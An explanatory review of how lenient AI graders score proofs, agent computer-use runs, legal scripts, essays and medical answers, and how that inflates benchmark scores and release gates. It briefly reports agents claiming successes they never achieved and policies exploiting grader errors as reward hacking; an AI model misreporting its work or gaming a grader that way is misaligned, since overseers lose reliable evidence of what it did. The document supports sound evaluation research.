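# Leniency in AI graders and its effects on training and release decisions

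## AI graders and how leniency is measured

An AI grader is a large language model that scores another model's output or marks it pass or fail. Papers also call it a judge, verifier, evaluator or autorater. Developers use AI graders because experts cannot read everything that models write, and because much of it, such as a summary or feedback on a student's program, has no answer key that a simple script could check it against. A grader is lenient when it gives higher scores than experts give to the same outputs, or passes more of them, and strict when it does the reverse. Researchers have found leniency in several technical fields, strictness on many essays and mixed results in medicine. These results are hard to compare, partly because the usual statistics for checking a grader, correlation and agreement with humans, can be very high even when the grader is very lenient.

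### What a grader receives and returns

The prompt to a grader contains the output under review, some statement of the criteria, and usually the task behind the output. The grader returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation. It sometimes also suggests improvements, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, their critique of AI grading.

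*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the early formats. The grader either picked the better of two answers (or declared a tie) or scored a single answer, and for some questions the prompt included a reference solution. On ten mathematics questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 took a wrong answer for a right one 14 times out of 20 without the reference and 3 times out of 20 with it. Two other formats are now common. A pass-or-fail grader returns only a verdict, while a rubric grader marks an answer against a written list of criteria, often weighted, and the developer adds up the marks.

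The simplest use of grades is to report a score. A developer runs a model on a benchmark and publishes the share of outputs that the grader passed. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes the reward. The model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The policy can therefore learn to exploit any error that the grader repeats. When the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not, researchers call this reward hacking. A grade can also act as a release gate, a check that an output must pass before anyone uses it or a model must pass before its developer deploys it. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper largely from Meta, that the shares graders report feed directly into release decisions.

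### Offset, error rates and central tendency

When grades are numbers, the simplest measure of leniency is the offset, which is the grader's score minus the experts' score, averaged over all outputs. A positive offset means the grader is lenient.

When a grader gives pass/fail verdicts, measuring its leniency requires two rates. The false-accept rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that the grader passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it fails. Many papers call these the false-positive and false-negative rates, or one minus specificity and one minus sensitivity. These labels are swapped in much safety work, where the "positive" class is the violation, so readers need to check which class a paper treats as positive.

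Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, reports two measures of leniency for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a known selection of ten checklist elements, and had the model grade them. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it credited an average of 0.46 elements too many. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were false acceptances. The errors were also concentrated, with 5 of the 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors.

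The offset is an average, so it can hide leniency. Human raters often avoid the ends of a scale, which makes them overrate the worst work and underrate the best. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003), a guide to the statistics of human rating, calls this habit central tendency and treats it as a separate effect from leniency. AI graders can have it too. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), Zhang, Elluri and colleagues asked several models to score 597 drawings of a clock face, a screening test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that human raters had scored 0, and a 4 to drawings that humans had scored 5. Yet 92% of GPT-5's scores fell within one point of the human score, about the same as for a vision model trained on the task. Errors of one point at each end cancel in the average, so a grader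 can have an offset near zero and still overrate the bad outputs that a release gate is meant to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader accepts 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones, roughly the rates Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured in *Beyond Consensus* for feedback on student programs. Its false-reject rate is 4% and its false-accept rate is 75%. The table shows the results when this grader scores two models that each write 1,000 answers.

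| Experts' verdicts | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Reported share good | True share good | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 good, 100 bad | 864 | 75 | 93.9% | 90% | 88.9% |
| 600 good, 400 bad | 576 | 300 | 87.6% | 60% | 67.6% |

On the stronger model the grader agrees with the experts 88.9% of the time. That sounds respectable, but a script that accepted everything would have agreed 90% of the time. On the weaker model the grader turns a true 60% into a reported 87.6%. The general formula is

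inflation = (bad share × false-accept rate) − (good share × false-reject rate).

A grader that passes 75% of bad answers and fails 4% of good ones adds 3.9 points to the score of a stronger model that gives 90% good answers (0.10 × 0.75 − 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.039). It adds 27.6 points to the score of a weaker model that gives 60% good answers (0.40 × 0.75 − 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.276). The grader's leniency is therefore not a fixed number of points. The same error rates would lower the score of a model with more than 94.9% good answers, because the grader would fail more good answers than it passed bad ones.

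The grader also shrinks the gap between the two models, from 30 points in the experts' grading to 6.3. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, measures this loss. It is the share of good outputs accepted minus the share of bad outputs accepted, here 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate has a J of 0. Collot and colleagues show that the reported difference between two models equals the true difference multiplied by J, which here gives 0.21 × 30 = 6.3. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models, which is false if it favors outputs from its own model family. J also doesn't distinguish lenient graders from strict ones. A grader that accepted 25% of good outputs and 4% of bad ones would be extremely strict but have the same J, so reports need to give both error rates alongside it.

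An early attempt to put a number on leniency itself came from Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. They had language models mark the answers of nine other models to 400 trivia questions and compared the marks with human ones. They then assumed that a grader gives the right verdict with some probability P<sub>c</sub>, and that in all other cases it pays no attention to the answer and marks it "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>, which they called the leniency bias. Solving for the two gives

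P<sub>c</sub> = share of good answers accepted + share of bad answers rejected − 1,

P<sub>+</sub> = false-accept rate ÷ (1 − P<sub>c</sub>).

The first of these is the same as Youden's J. The second was well above 0.5 for most graders, including Llama 2 70B (0.99), Llama 3 70B (0.90) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.69). Thakur and colleagues interpreted values above 0.5 as a tendency to answer "correct" when in doubt.

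This tendency does not necessarily inflate scores. Because 1 − P<sub>c</sub> is the sum of the two error rates, P<sub>+</sub> is the break-even point of the inflation formula (94.9% for the grader in the example). A grader overstates a model's score only when the model's true share of good answers is below the grader's P<sub>+</sub>. GPT-4 Turbo's P<sub>+</sub> of 0.69 was close to the average share of correct answers among the nine models, and the grader gave most of them slightly lower scores than the humans did.

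### A shifted threshold or poor discrimination

A high false-accept rate can have two quite different causes. The grader may separate good work from bad well enough and simply set the bar too low, or it may be unable to see the difference. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers detect faint signals, measures these separately. It treats each output as carrying some amount of evidence of quality, and the grader as accepting whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the good and bad outputs on that scale of evidence. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H the share of good outputs accepted, F the share of bad outputs accepted, and z the inverse of the normal distribution function, the standard estimates, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are

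d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means the grader is reluctant to accept. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that a grader's accuracy can change because it discriminates better or because its threshold has moved, and that a single accuracy figure cannot show which.

The grader in the example has a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −1.2, which means it distinguishes good answers from bad ones poorly and sets a very low bar. Suppose its developer raised the bar to the midpoint and changed nothing else. If good and bad outputs are equally spread out, as the theory usually assumes, the grader would then accept about 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. J would double to 0.41, making the grader more useful for comparing models. But the stronger model, with 900 good answers in 1,000, would get a reported score of about 66%, and a gate would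 reject three in ten good answers.

If a grader is lenient because its threshold is too low, a developer can raise the pass mark, tighten the instructions, or subtract an offset measured on a calibration set, which is a small sample that experts have labeled. If the grader cannot reliably tell good work from bad, these changes only reduce false accepts by increasing false rejects. It then needs additional help, such as a reference answer, a way to run the code, or a more capable underlying model.

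### What correlation and agreement conceal

Researchers most often check a grader by correlating its scores with human scores, but this can't reveal whether the grader is uniformly lenient or harsh. The correlation coefficient subtracts each rater's average before comparing scores, so adding 10 points to every score the grader gives doesn't change it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary grader that scores 0.3 points below the experts on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its kappa, which measures actual agreement, is 0.45.

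In practice, a grader's correlation with human scores does not show how lenient it is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam marked out of 1,000. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, which made the models look nearly interchangeable, but their average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points. In the trivia data of Thakur and colleagues, a small model, Mistral 7B, ranked nine models almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but scored every one of them too high, by about 10 points on average. The excess was under 5 points for the best model and 13 or more for the two weakest, as the inflation formula predicts.

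Choices between two answers hide an offset even better, because adding the same bonus to both scores doesn't change which answer wins. The choice also doesn't show whether the winner is good. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, as often as humans agreed with each other. That result did much to justify AI graders, but it concerned preferences, so a grader that rated every answer two points too high could have matched it.

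When most outputs are good, a grader can score high on simple agreement by passing nearly everything. Thakur and colleagues found graders that agreed with humans on over 90% of answers but still misstated a model's score by more than 10 points. Relying on agreement can even lead a developer to choose the more lenient of two graders. Collot and colleagues describe two safety graders tested on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. The first missed 24% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. The second missed 43% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second had higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most responses were acceptable, but the first had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

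Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, so they can show when a high agreement rate is misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that, in a category where one verdict dominated, safety graders agreed with one another on a high percentage of items but had chance-corrected agreement near zero or below it. But these statistics also change with the mix of outputs. The same grader from the example has a kappa of 0.25 when 90% of answers are good and 0.08 when 99% are. A low kappa also does not show whether the errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict.

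Measuring leniency requires labels from outside the grader. Some teams try to avoid expert labels and instead report how consistent a grader's marks are with one another. Zhu tested one such statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank answers in the same way. It was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it could not distinguish a lenient grader from a perfect one. Sunkavalli found that averaging several scores from the same model made the result more stable but not more accurate, as expected when the error is systematic.

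### Experts as an uncertain reference

Those human labels also contain errors. The problem is slight on trivia questions with listed answers, where the human markers in Thakur and colleagues' study matched their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time, but it grows on harder material. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators, screened for relevant expertise, compare each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer. Even after a 350-task pilot with a minimum accuracy of 80%, the annotators' average kappa with one another was only 0.801. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers often have not settled what humans are judging in open-ended writing. For one widely used set of human ratings of news summaries, annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later studies validated AI graders against those ratings but used other definitions of fluency, scales of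 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one summary at a time.

Expert error distorts the false-accept rate most when bad outputs are rare. If experts wrongly fail just 2% of the good answers from the model with 900 good and 100 bad answers, they label 118 answers bad, 18 of which are good. A flawless grader would pass those 18 and appear to have a false-accept rate of 15%. Experts can also overlook flaws, which makes a grader that correctly fails the flawed answers look too strict.

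The differences among AI graders are better established than their distance from human experts. Leniency is measured against human scores, which for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays came from online correction services, with no record of who marked which essay. Different markers might have produced a different baseline. The 219-point spread among the models does not depend on that baseline, and it remained when Sunkavalli measured each model against the average of all twelve. On a second set of essays, in English, the AI graders differed in average severity by 15% to 33% of the score range, compared with about 1% for two trained humans.

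## Comparisons with experts in mathematics, law, payments, computer use and essays

The most direct way to measure leniency is to have experts and AI graders mark the same work and compare the results. Researchers have done this for university mathematics proofs, recordings of AI agents using computers, explanations of payment risk, scripts from a Polish legal exam and school essays. In all but the essays, AI graders usually gave higher marks than people did, by between about half a point out of 10 and 63 points out of 100. Every study that tested several graders found exceptions, and some graders were extremely strict on essays.

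### Mathematical proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses 272 problems from ten fields of mathematics and theoretical computer science, at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five AI models tried every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 expert evaluators all had a PhD, were studying for one or had taken courses at that level, and each marked proofs in the areas where they publish. Two experts marked each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The marking took more than 1,000 hours.

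The experts graded proofs on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. A complete proof earned 1, and a proof with a small oversight, such as a missing edge case, earned 0.9. A logical error, even a small, isolated one, lowered the score to 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues counted 0.9 or more as a pass, so a proof could pass with a small oversight but not with a logical error.

Seven AI graders then marked the same proofs, of which the experts had passed 67.7%. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, passed 90.2%, while DeepSeek-V3 (72.2%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (74.1%) came closest to the experts. In the field of mathematics where each grader was most lenient, the average score was too high by 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max (both in combinatorics), 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5.

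DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was close to the experts' mainly because its errors canceled out. The table shows the error rates that produced three of the pass rates. The false-reject rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick were calculated from the other figures using the inflation formula.

| Grader | Pass rate (experts: 67.7%) | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
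| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2.5% |

A release gate that relied on DeepSeek-V3 would pass two in five bad proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across the ten fields, would do hardly any better. Llama 4 Maverick's error rates are almost the same as those Jain and colleagues measured for feedback on student programs. Llama 4 Maverick separated good proofs from bad only slightly less well than DeepSeek-V3 (d′ of about 1.3 against 1.4). Its pass rate was much higher mostly because it used a lower threshold (c of about −1.3 against −0.4).

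The direction of the error also depended on the field. In complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts on average, and xAI's Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted proofs that left out routine steps in standard integrals, while the AI graders marked them down.

A simpler cause, the difference in proof quality between the two fields, probably contributed. The experts passed only 27.3% of the combinatorics proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1% of those by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The models did far better in complex analysis. Even a grader with fixed error rates becomes strict on average once the share of good work passes its break-even point, about 76% for DeepSeek-V3. But a shortfall of 0.14 per proof looks too large to come from proof quality alone, so the omitted steps may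 well matter too.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested several other explanations for the leniency. Graders showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own family. A pass-or-fail prompt produced the same leniency, so the six-step scale did not cause it. Formatting had some influence. Scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro's did not.

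Gonzalez and colleagues also gave the graders a stricter rubric, which penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignored the added instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the experts had marked with the original rubric, so a grader that followed the new one might have agreed with them less.

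The prompt may also have put some graders at a disadvantage. It required them to give a score alone first and justify it only afterward, so a model that reasons in its visible answer could not check the proof before marking it.

### Recordings of computer use

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied graders that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The researchers assembled recordings of 1,019 runs by agents on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. Each recording contains the agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Three annotators independently labeled each run a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers together decided the cases where the annotators disagreed. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer, and the graders' prompt contained the same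 rule. By these labels, 43% of the runs were successes.

Sun and colleagues then tested 27 graders, giving each the agent's text and the last five screenshots. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, agreeing with the labels on 89.7% of runs. It accepted 11.1% of the failed runs and rejected 8.9% of the successful ones. The small open model Qwen3-VL-30B was far more lenient, accepting 53.7% of the failed runs and rejecting 0.2% of the successful ones. Its verdicts would give a success rate of about 74% for the whole collection, whereas those of Claude Opus 4.8 would give about 46%, close to the true 43%. A few graders leaned toward strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 19.1% of the successes and accepted 12.8% of the failures.

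The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which accounted for two-thirds of all wrong verdicts. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all graders, and by about two to one among the strongest. Sun and colleagues report that accepting unfinished tasks made up at least 48% of every grader's errors. That doesn't quite fit their accuracy figures for the stricter models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected about 84 runs and wrongly accepted about 74 for any reason, but the pattern holds for most graders.

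The graders did much worse on a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. Failures made up 70% of this subset. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 69.7% of the runs correctly, which is no better than marking every run as a failure, though it wrongly accepted about 30% of the failures and wrongly rejected about 30% of the successes. The average grader was right 52% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of the failures. In many of these runs, the agent ended by claiming a success it had not achieved. The subset helps identify what graders miss, but not how often they miss it in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose the runs for their difficulty. The annotators' disagreement also makes the labels less certain.

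To find out what the graders relied on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change to the grader's input | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove the reasoning only | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Change which screenshots the grader receives | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Rerunning the same grader on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of verdicts, and the choice of screenshots had no measurable effect beyond that. The graders depended much more on the agent's own account of its work. Sun and colleagues infer that this is why a confident claim of success deceives graders. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Removing the text made graders less accurate, so it helped them on balance. A direct test would alter only the agent's closing claim.

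A majority vote of the top three graders was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single grader, because strong graders tended to be wrong about the same runs. On 99% of the runs, at least one grader in the pool gave the right verdict, but voting provides no way to tell which grader that is.

Sun and colleagues therefore trained two graders for this purpose, called OS-Shepherd, from open Qwen3.5 models. Labeling enough runs by hand would have cost too much, so they had several strong AI graders judge a large pool of runs and kept those on which nearly all the graders agreed. They fine-tuned the models on about 96,600 examples from this pool, then used reinforcement learning on failed runs that the fine-tuned grader accepted on some attempts and rejected on others. The table compares the OS-Shepherd graders with the original models and Claude Opus 4.8.

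| Grader | False accepts, all runs | False rejects, all runs | False accepts, hard runs | False rejects, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1% | 1.1% | 85.9% | 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 7.6% | 63.1% | 16.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |

Training removed most of the graders' leniency, but they now reject many more successful runs. The smaller model's Youden's J rose from 0.59 to 0.73, so its verdicts became more useful for comparing agents. But d′ did not improve for either model. It went from about 2.5 to 2.2 for the smaller model and stayed at about 2.1 for the larger one. This suggests that training mainly raised the threshold for passing a run and did not make the graders better at telling success from failure. The smaller model's drop in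 d′ may be noise, since its value before training rests on about five wrong rejections.

Sun and colleagues found much the same on three benchmarks that other groups had built. OS-Shepherd caught more failures than ordinary open models where successes were common and recognized somewhat fewer successes elsewhere, while its average of the two rates stayed about the same. They tested only the fully trained models on these benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

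The main advantage of OS-Shepherd is its price. Judging the full set once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest reinforcement learning run needs about 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Without OS-Shepherd, a developer who can't afford the most accurate graders would have to use other cheap ones, most of which are very lenient.

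### Payment risk

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, a Visa Research study, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain why some types of merchant are riskier than others for a payment network. Each explanation covered five levels of risk, from grocery stores at the lowest to categories such as betting at the highest. Each model then graded all five explanations, including its own, out of 10. Twenty-six payment professionals graded the explanations by the same criteria, without knowing which model had written each one.

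On average, the AI graders scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the experts did. The offset was nearly the same, 0.43, when Wang and colleagues hid the names of the models that wrote the texts. Of the 25 combinations of grader and text, 23 had a positive offset and the other two had offsets of −0.01. One of those two may be a calculation error. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's marks for GPT-5.1's text on the five criteria average 9.0, but the final score, which should equal that average, is listed as 8.8.

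Wang and colleagues single out GPT-5.1 as the grader closest to human judgment, with an offset of −0.01. That figure covers only its score for its own text. Across all five texts, their data give these average offsets:

| Grader | Average offset from the experts |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.27 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.46 |
| Grok 4 | +0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.68 |

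Every grader was lenient, though two were much less so than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were most lenient toward their own texts, which they overrated by more than one point. But favoring their own work explains only a small part of the overall leniency, since the average offset is still about 0.42 without the self-assigned scores.

The graders' average scores ranked the five texts in the same order as the experts' did. The graders' averages ranged from 8.35 to 9.33 and the experts' from 7.73 to 8.88, so the graders scored the texts higher by a nearly constant amount, which could push a poor text above a fixed pass mark.

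The offset is small compared with the differences among the experts, whose scores for a single text had a standard deviation of 0.67 to 0.88, so neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have stood out on the expert panel. With 26 experts, the average score for each text is fairly reliable, but five texts on one subject are too few to predict how these AI graders would score other work.

### A Polish legal exam

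A much larger gap appeared in a study of the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam under the same time limits as human candidates. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o also marked them, using a copy of the correct legal analysis and criteria taken from the committee's documents.

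| Script | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three scripts, and GPT-4o would have passed them all easily. It scored them about 63 points higher than the committee on average. It also barely distinguished between the scripts. The committee put 29 points between the best and the worst, while GPT-4o put 5 between them and gave the highest mark to a different script. Subtracting 63 points from each of GPT-4o's scores would correct the average but still give the weakest script 22 points, compared with the committee's 8.

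Nearly all of the gap came from the legal substance. For language, the committee gave the scripts 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8. The committee awarded nothing for legal provisions, finding that the models had cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones where they were irrelevant. According to Karp and colleagues, the drafts looked so professional that they at first impressed even the committee members, who discovered the flaws only on closer reading.

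GPT-4o made these errors even though it had the correct analysis to compare with. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, reference solutions greatly helped GPT-4 grade answers to mathematics questions. They may help less with a long legal argument, because the grader must still work out whether each step is sound when the wording differs from the reference.

The experts' marks have weaknesses too. The committee reviewed the scripts after finishing with the human candidates, so it probably knew AI had written them. The published account of its comments also contains a contradiction. The committee reportedly faulted Claude's draft for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1's for naming several when the case required one. Neither problem could plausibly explain a difference of more than 50 points.

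The larger limitation is that the comparison covers only three failing scripts and one grader, GPT-4o, which was first released in 2024. GPT-4o marked no scripts by successful candidates, so the comparison cannot show whether it would have scored good work higher. Karp and colleagues also used a single grading prompt, whereas trials on other exam scripts have tested stricter prompts.

### Essays

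Essays are the main exception to the pattern of leniency. Students wrote them, whereas AI models wrote the other material. Sunkavalli's audit is the most statistically careful of these comparisons. Besides the Brazilian practice essays, it covered 1,400 English essays, each already marked by two trained raters. Twelve models from four companies scored each Brazilian essay three times. Only eleven did the same for the English essays, because the twelfth model's provider withdrew access partway through the study.

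Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to highlight only the convenient results. The main analysis used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners. The model treats each mark as depending on the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the grader's strictness, so it estimates strictness separately from essay quality.

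On the Brazilian essays, eleven of the twelve graders differed reliably from the human reference. The direction and size of the difference depended on the model. In the worst case, a grader wrongly failed 56% of essays at a pass mark. Differences in severity among the graders accounted for 16.7% of the variation in scores, more than any other source except the essays themselves.

The English essays allow a better comparison with trained raters because the origins of the human marks are known. Adjusted for how widely each rater spread its marks, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the trained raters. The models were also less accurate than a second human rater on three of the four English essay sets.

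A grader's strictness depended on the model version and sometimes on the wording of the rubric. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, mostly successive versions from the same family, and severity changed in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched versions between two exams could see scores drop sharply even if its students wrote just as well. Paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the graders' order of strictness in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but changed it considerably in English (0.56). A developer who measures a grader's severity with one prompt can't assume it will be the same with another.

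These differences matter whenever someone uses the score itself, for example to decide who passes or to compare one year with the next, but they matter less for ranking essays that a single grader has marked. Sunkavalli also tested whether strictness affects how the graders rank against each other. Researchers often rank graders by quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human scores that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A strict grader does badly on this measure even if it orders the essays well, so correcting for its strictness might raise its rank.

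The audit found no convincing case of strictness changing the ranking of graders. Among the 66 possible pairs of graders, the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. A real reversal smaller than 0.107 would have gone undetected, so the test doesn't prove that strictness never changes the ranking.

Another registered prediction was wrong. Sunkavalli expected new versions of a model to become stricter or more lenient while agreeing with human scores as much as before, but agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. A team that tracked weighted kappa would probably have noticed a change, but not whether the model had become stricter or more lenient.

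### The limits of side-by-side comparison

The studies of proofs and computer use are strong evidence that leniency is common in those tasks, because each covers more than 1,000 outputs, has careful human labels and reports both kinds of error. The studies of payment risk and the Polish exam show that large or consistent offsets can occur in professional work, but their samples of five texts and three scripts are too small to show how often.

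The sizes of the offsets cannot be compared across fields because they depend on which work the researchers chose. All three Polish scripts deserved to fail, so a grader could get their pass-or-fail result wrong only by being lenient. About a third of the proofs were bad, and Sunkavalli sampled the Brazilian essays from across the range of human scores, so graders could err in either direction on both. These choices alone could explain some of the contrast between lenient marking of technical work and strict marking of essays.

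A grader can also look lenient or strict because its standards differ from the experts'. The mathematicians readily accepted omitted steps that some graders penalized, and it is debatable which of them was right for a student exercise. The computer-use study counted a correct but unchecked answer as a failure, so a grader that accepted one was wrong under the study's rules, though many users would have been satisfied with the result.

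These comparisons also cannot establish why graders are lenient. The technical work came from AI models and the essays from students, and the subjects, rubrics and proportions of bad work also differed. Comparisons with clinicians, some of which found AI graders more lenient and others stricter, have the same problem. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one feature of the task and hold the others fixed.

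Results for older graders may not apply to newer ones. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the model that marked the Polish exam, accepted 31.0% of failed computer tasks, while GPT-5.5, released about two years later, accepted 12.2%. But improvement on one task doesn't guarantee improvement on another. GPT-5.2 Pro was among the strongest models available when Gonzalez and colleagues tested it, and it still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

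## Comparisons with clinicians, and whether leniency grows with the stakes

AI graders pass many flawed proofs and unfinished computer tasks, so they may also be lenient in medicine, and perhaps most lenient where mistakes do the most harm. Medical studies can test this because clinicians have rated the safety of the same AI output that the graders judged, and have sometimes recorded how serious each error was.

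In the medical studies, graders were lenient on average in some and strict in others, and they missed between 10% and 87% of severe errors. These figures alone don't show whether leniency grows with the stakes, which would mean that graders miss a larger share of severe errors than of mild ones. The little evidence that compares the two shows no clear difference, but it is too thin to rule one out.

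### Average offsets in medicine

GPT-5 graded more leniently than clinicians in a small study of childhood arthritis. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 model recommended treatments for ten real cases, and three pediatric rheumatologists and GPT-5 scored the recommendations from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (excellent). GPT-5's average score was higher than the rheumatologists' on all four criteria, by 0.5 points for the choice of treatment, 0.4 for attention to the patient's preferences, 0.2 for safety and 0.1 for factual consistency.

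GPT-5 was sometimes stricter than the rheumatologists on safety, though. One rheumatologist gave higher average safety scores than GPT-5 did. In two of the ten cases, GPT-5 rated safety unacceptable when all three rheumatologists had accepted it, mainly because the recommendations left out details of dosing and monitoring. The rheumatologists are also an uncertain reference. When each recommended a treatment independently, no two agreed on more than one case in ten.

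In a much larger study, an AI grader's overall pass rate nearly matched that of physicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant that answers questions about surgery. Two physicians independently judged each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician's help if necessary. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that powered the assistant. It passed 35 of the 357 incorrect responses (9.8%) and failed 50 of the 928 correct ones (5.4%). Overall, it rated 71.1% of the responses correct, compared with 72.2% for the physicians.

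The two kinds of error nearly canceled out because most of the responses were correct. According to the inflation formula, if an assistant were right only half the time, the same grader would overstate its score by about two points. Still, the grader's Youden's J of 0.85 is far higher than the proof graders'. It probably helped that the grader followed the physicians' own decision rules step by step, could consult approved clinical guidance, and used a prompt that Collaco and colleagues had refined on 132 trial questions. Many of its wrong rejections came from high standards. Half were of responses rejected as incomplete or too vague, and a fifth were of responses rejected for generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care. Collaco and colleagues did not compare the grader's errors on dangerous mistakes with its errors on harmless ones.

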